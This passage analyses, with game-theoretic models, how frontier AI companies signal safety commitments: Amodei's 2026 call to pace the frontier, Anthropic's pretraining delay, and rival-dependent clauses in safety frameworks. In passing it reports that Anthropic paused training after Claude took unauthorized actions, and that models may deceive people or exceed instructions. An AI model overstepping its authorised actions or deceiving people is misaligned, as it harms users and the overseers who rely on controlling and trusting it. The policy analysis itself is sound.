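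One historical example is the missile race of the 1950s, when the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme and the United States, believing it was behind, hurried to catch up. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

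The two models lead to different conclusions about openness because rivals can respond to each other in only one of them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms observe each other repeatedly and can punish one that speeds up, so they need to see each other's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues' states choose only once and can't punish anyone, so news that the race is close only gives them a reason to hurry. Openness about capabilities is therefore most useful when companies can still react. Evidence that a rival has tested its AI models doesn't carry the same risk, because in the testing game it can only encourage a developer to test too.

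### The delays of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps: evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed unilaterally to only the first. Amodei wrote that the second requires the whole industry, and that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

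A coordination type would propose this, since it wants to slow down if others do. But a committed skipper could endorse the same plan, because agreeing with an essay doesn't oblige it to slow down. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Their support is weak evidence of their types unless it commits them to something.

Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. If everyone slows down at once, the leader keeps its lead, so A may be larger for the leader than for its rivals. This doesn't make the proposal insincere, but self-interest and concern about safety would have led to the same essay. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up more, because it has to let its rival catch up.

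The delay that Amodei announced on November 30 is better evidence because Anthropic acted first. It had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls the delay very substantial and says that no safety incident caused it.

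How strongly this suggests that Anthropic is a committed tester depends on what it expected its rivals to do. In the example with costs on [−6, 8], 14 percent of developers are committed testers. If an observer sees a developer test and knows only that it follows the equilibrium threshold of 1, the chance that it is a committed tester rises to 29 percent. If the developer was sure that its rival was also testing, the chance is only 17 percent, because every developer with a cost below 6 would have tested. If it was sure that its rival was skipping, the chance is 100 percent.

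Anthropic had some reason to think that its closest rival was also slowing down. Reuters had reported in September that OpenAI shelved a new model after internal safety tests, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimates that OpenAI's safety problems set it back by about as long as Anthropic's delay. So Anthropic may have expected to lose less by delaying than if OpenAI had not slowed down.

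It is also unclear how large a sacrifice the delay was. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic also announced a trial in which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next. Lifland expects this wait to have a larger effect if the company keeps it up, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

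Another commenter asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up little by delaying, and many types of developer could have done the same. A third replies that someone inside the company would probably expose a false announcement. An evaluator with access to the training schedule could settle the question.

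Anthropic's earlier pause has a different explanation. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. A company that has just seen its model misbehave has learned that continuing is more dangerous than it thought, which lowers its c for that decision. Its pause is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in an ordinary month.

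The same is true of OpenAI's shelved model. The company ran tests and acted on the result at least once, but it might not have done the same with a model that customers would have liked despite its faults. A model that deceives people or exceeds its instructions may be a bad product as well as a dangerous one, in which case commercial motives could have been enough for OpenAI to shelve it.

The testing game assumes that testing costs the same whatever the tests find. For a real company, the largest cost may be having to cancel a release after a bad result, so its testing cost, c, should include the probability of a bad result multiplied by the cost of acting on it. A company that intends to release the model whatever the tests find avoids this cost, but its tests also do little for safety. Outsiders can't distinguish it from a careful company until a model fails its tests.

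A company's type also depends on how much restraint a decision involves. Anthropic can look like a committed tester because it brought in evaluators and delayed its training for six weeks without requiring rivals to do the same. It can look like a coordination type on a more general slowdown, which it wants the others to join. On a complete pause, it can look like a committed skipper, since Amodei rejects one as infeasible and undesirable, although he says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

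### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some companies have said that their safeguards may depend on what others do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 said that the company might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the existing risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said that the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Companies revise these documents often, so these clauses may not describe their current policies.

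The clauses are some of the most direct evidence that safeguards are strategic complements. Anthropic's reasoning implies that a company's safeguards achieve less when a rival has none, so S is positive. If the companies mainly wanted to free-ride, they would instead relax when their rivals were careful.

The clauses can't show how confident a company needs to be that its rivals will test. A company that would test whatever its rivals did doesn't need such a clause, but might include one to put pressure on them. A company that would skip testing in any case might include one as an excuse. The clauses also don't commit a company to keeping its safeguards when its rivals keep theirs.

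In the testing game on [0, 6.5], testing collapses because developers fear that their rivals will skip, before anyone has done so. OpenAI's clause required more than fear, since the company said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If two developers followed such a rule, each would begin by testing and would stop only after seeing the other skip, so fear alone could not start a collapse.

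The developers with the highest costs would be tempted to break the rule, because even a small chance of facing a developer that always skips testing makes testing too risky for them. They would follow the rule only if they faced a penalty for breaking it, such as an evaluator publicly reporting that they had dropped their tests without the evidence their own frameworks required.
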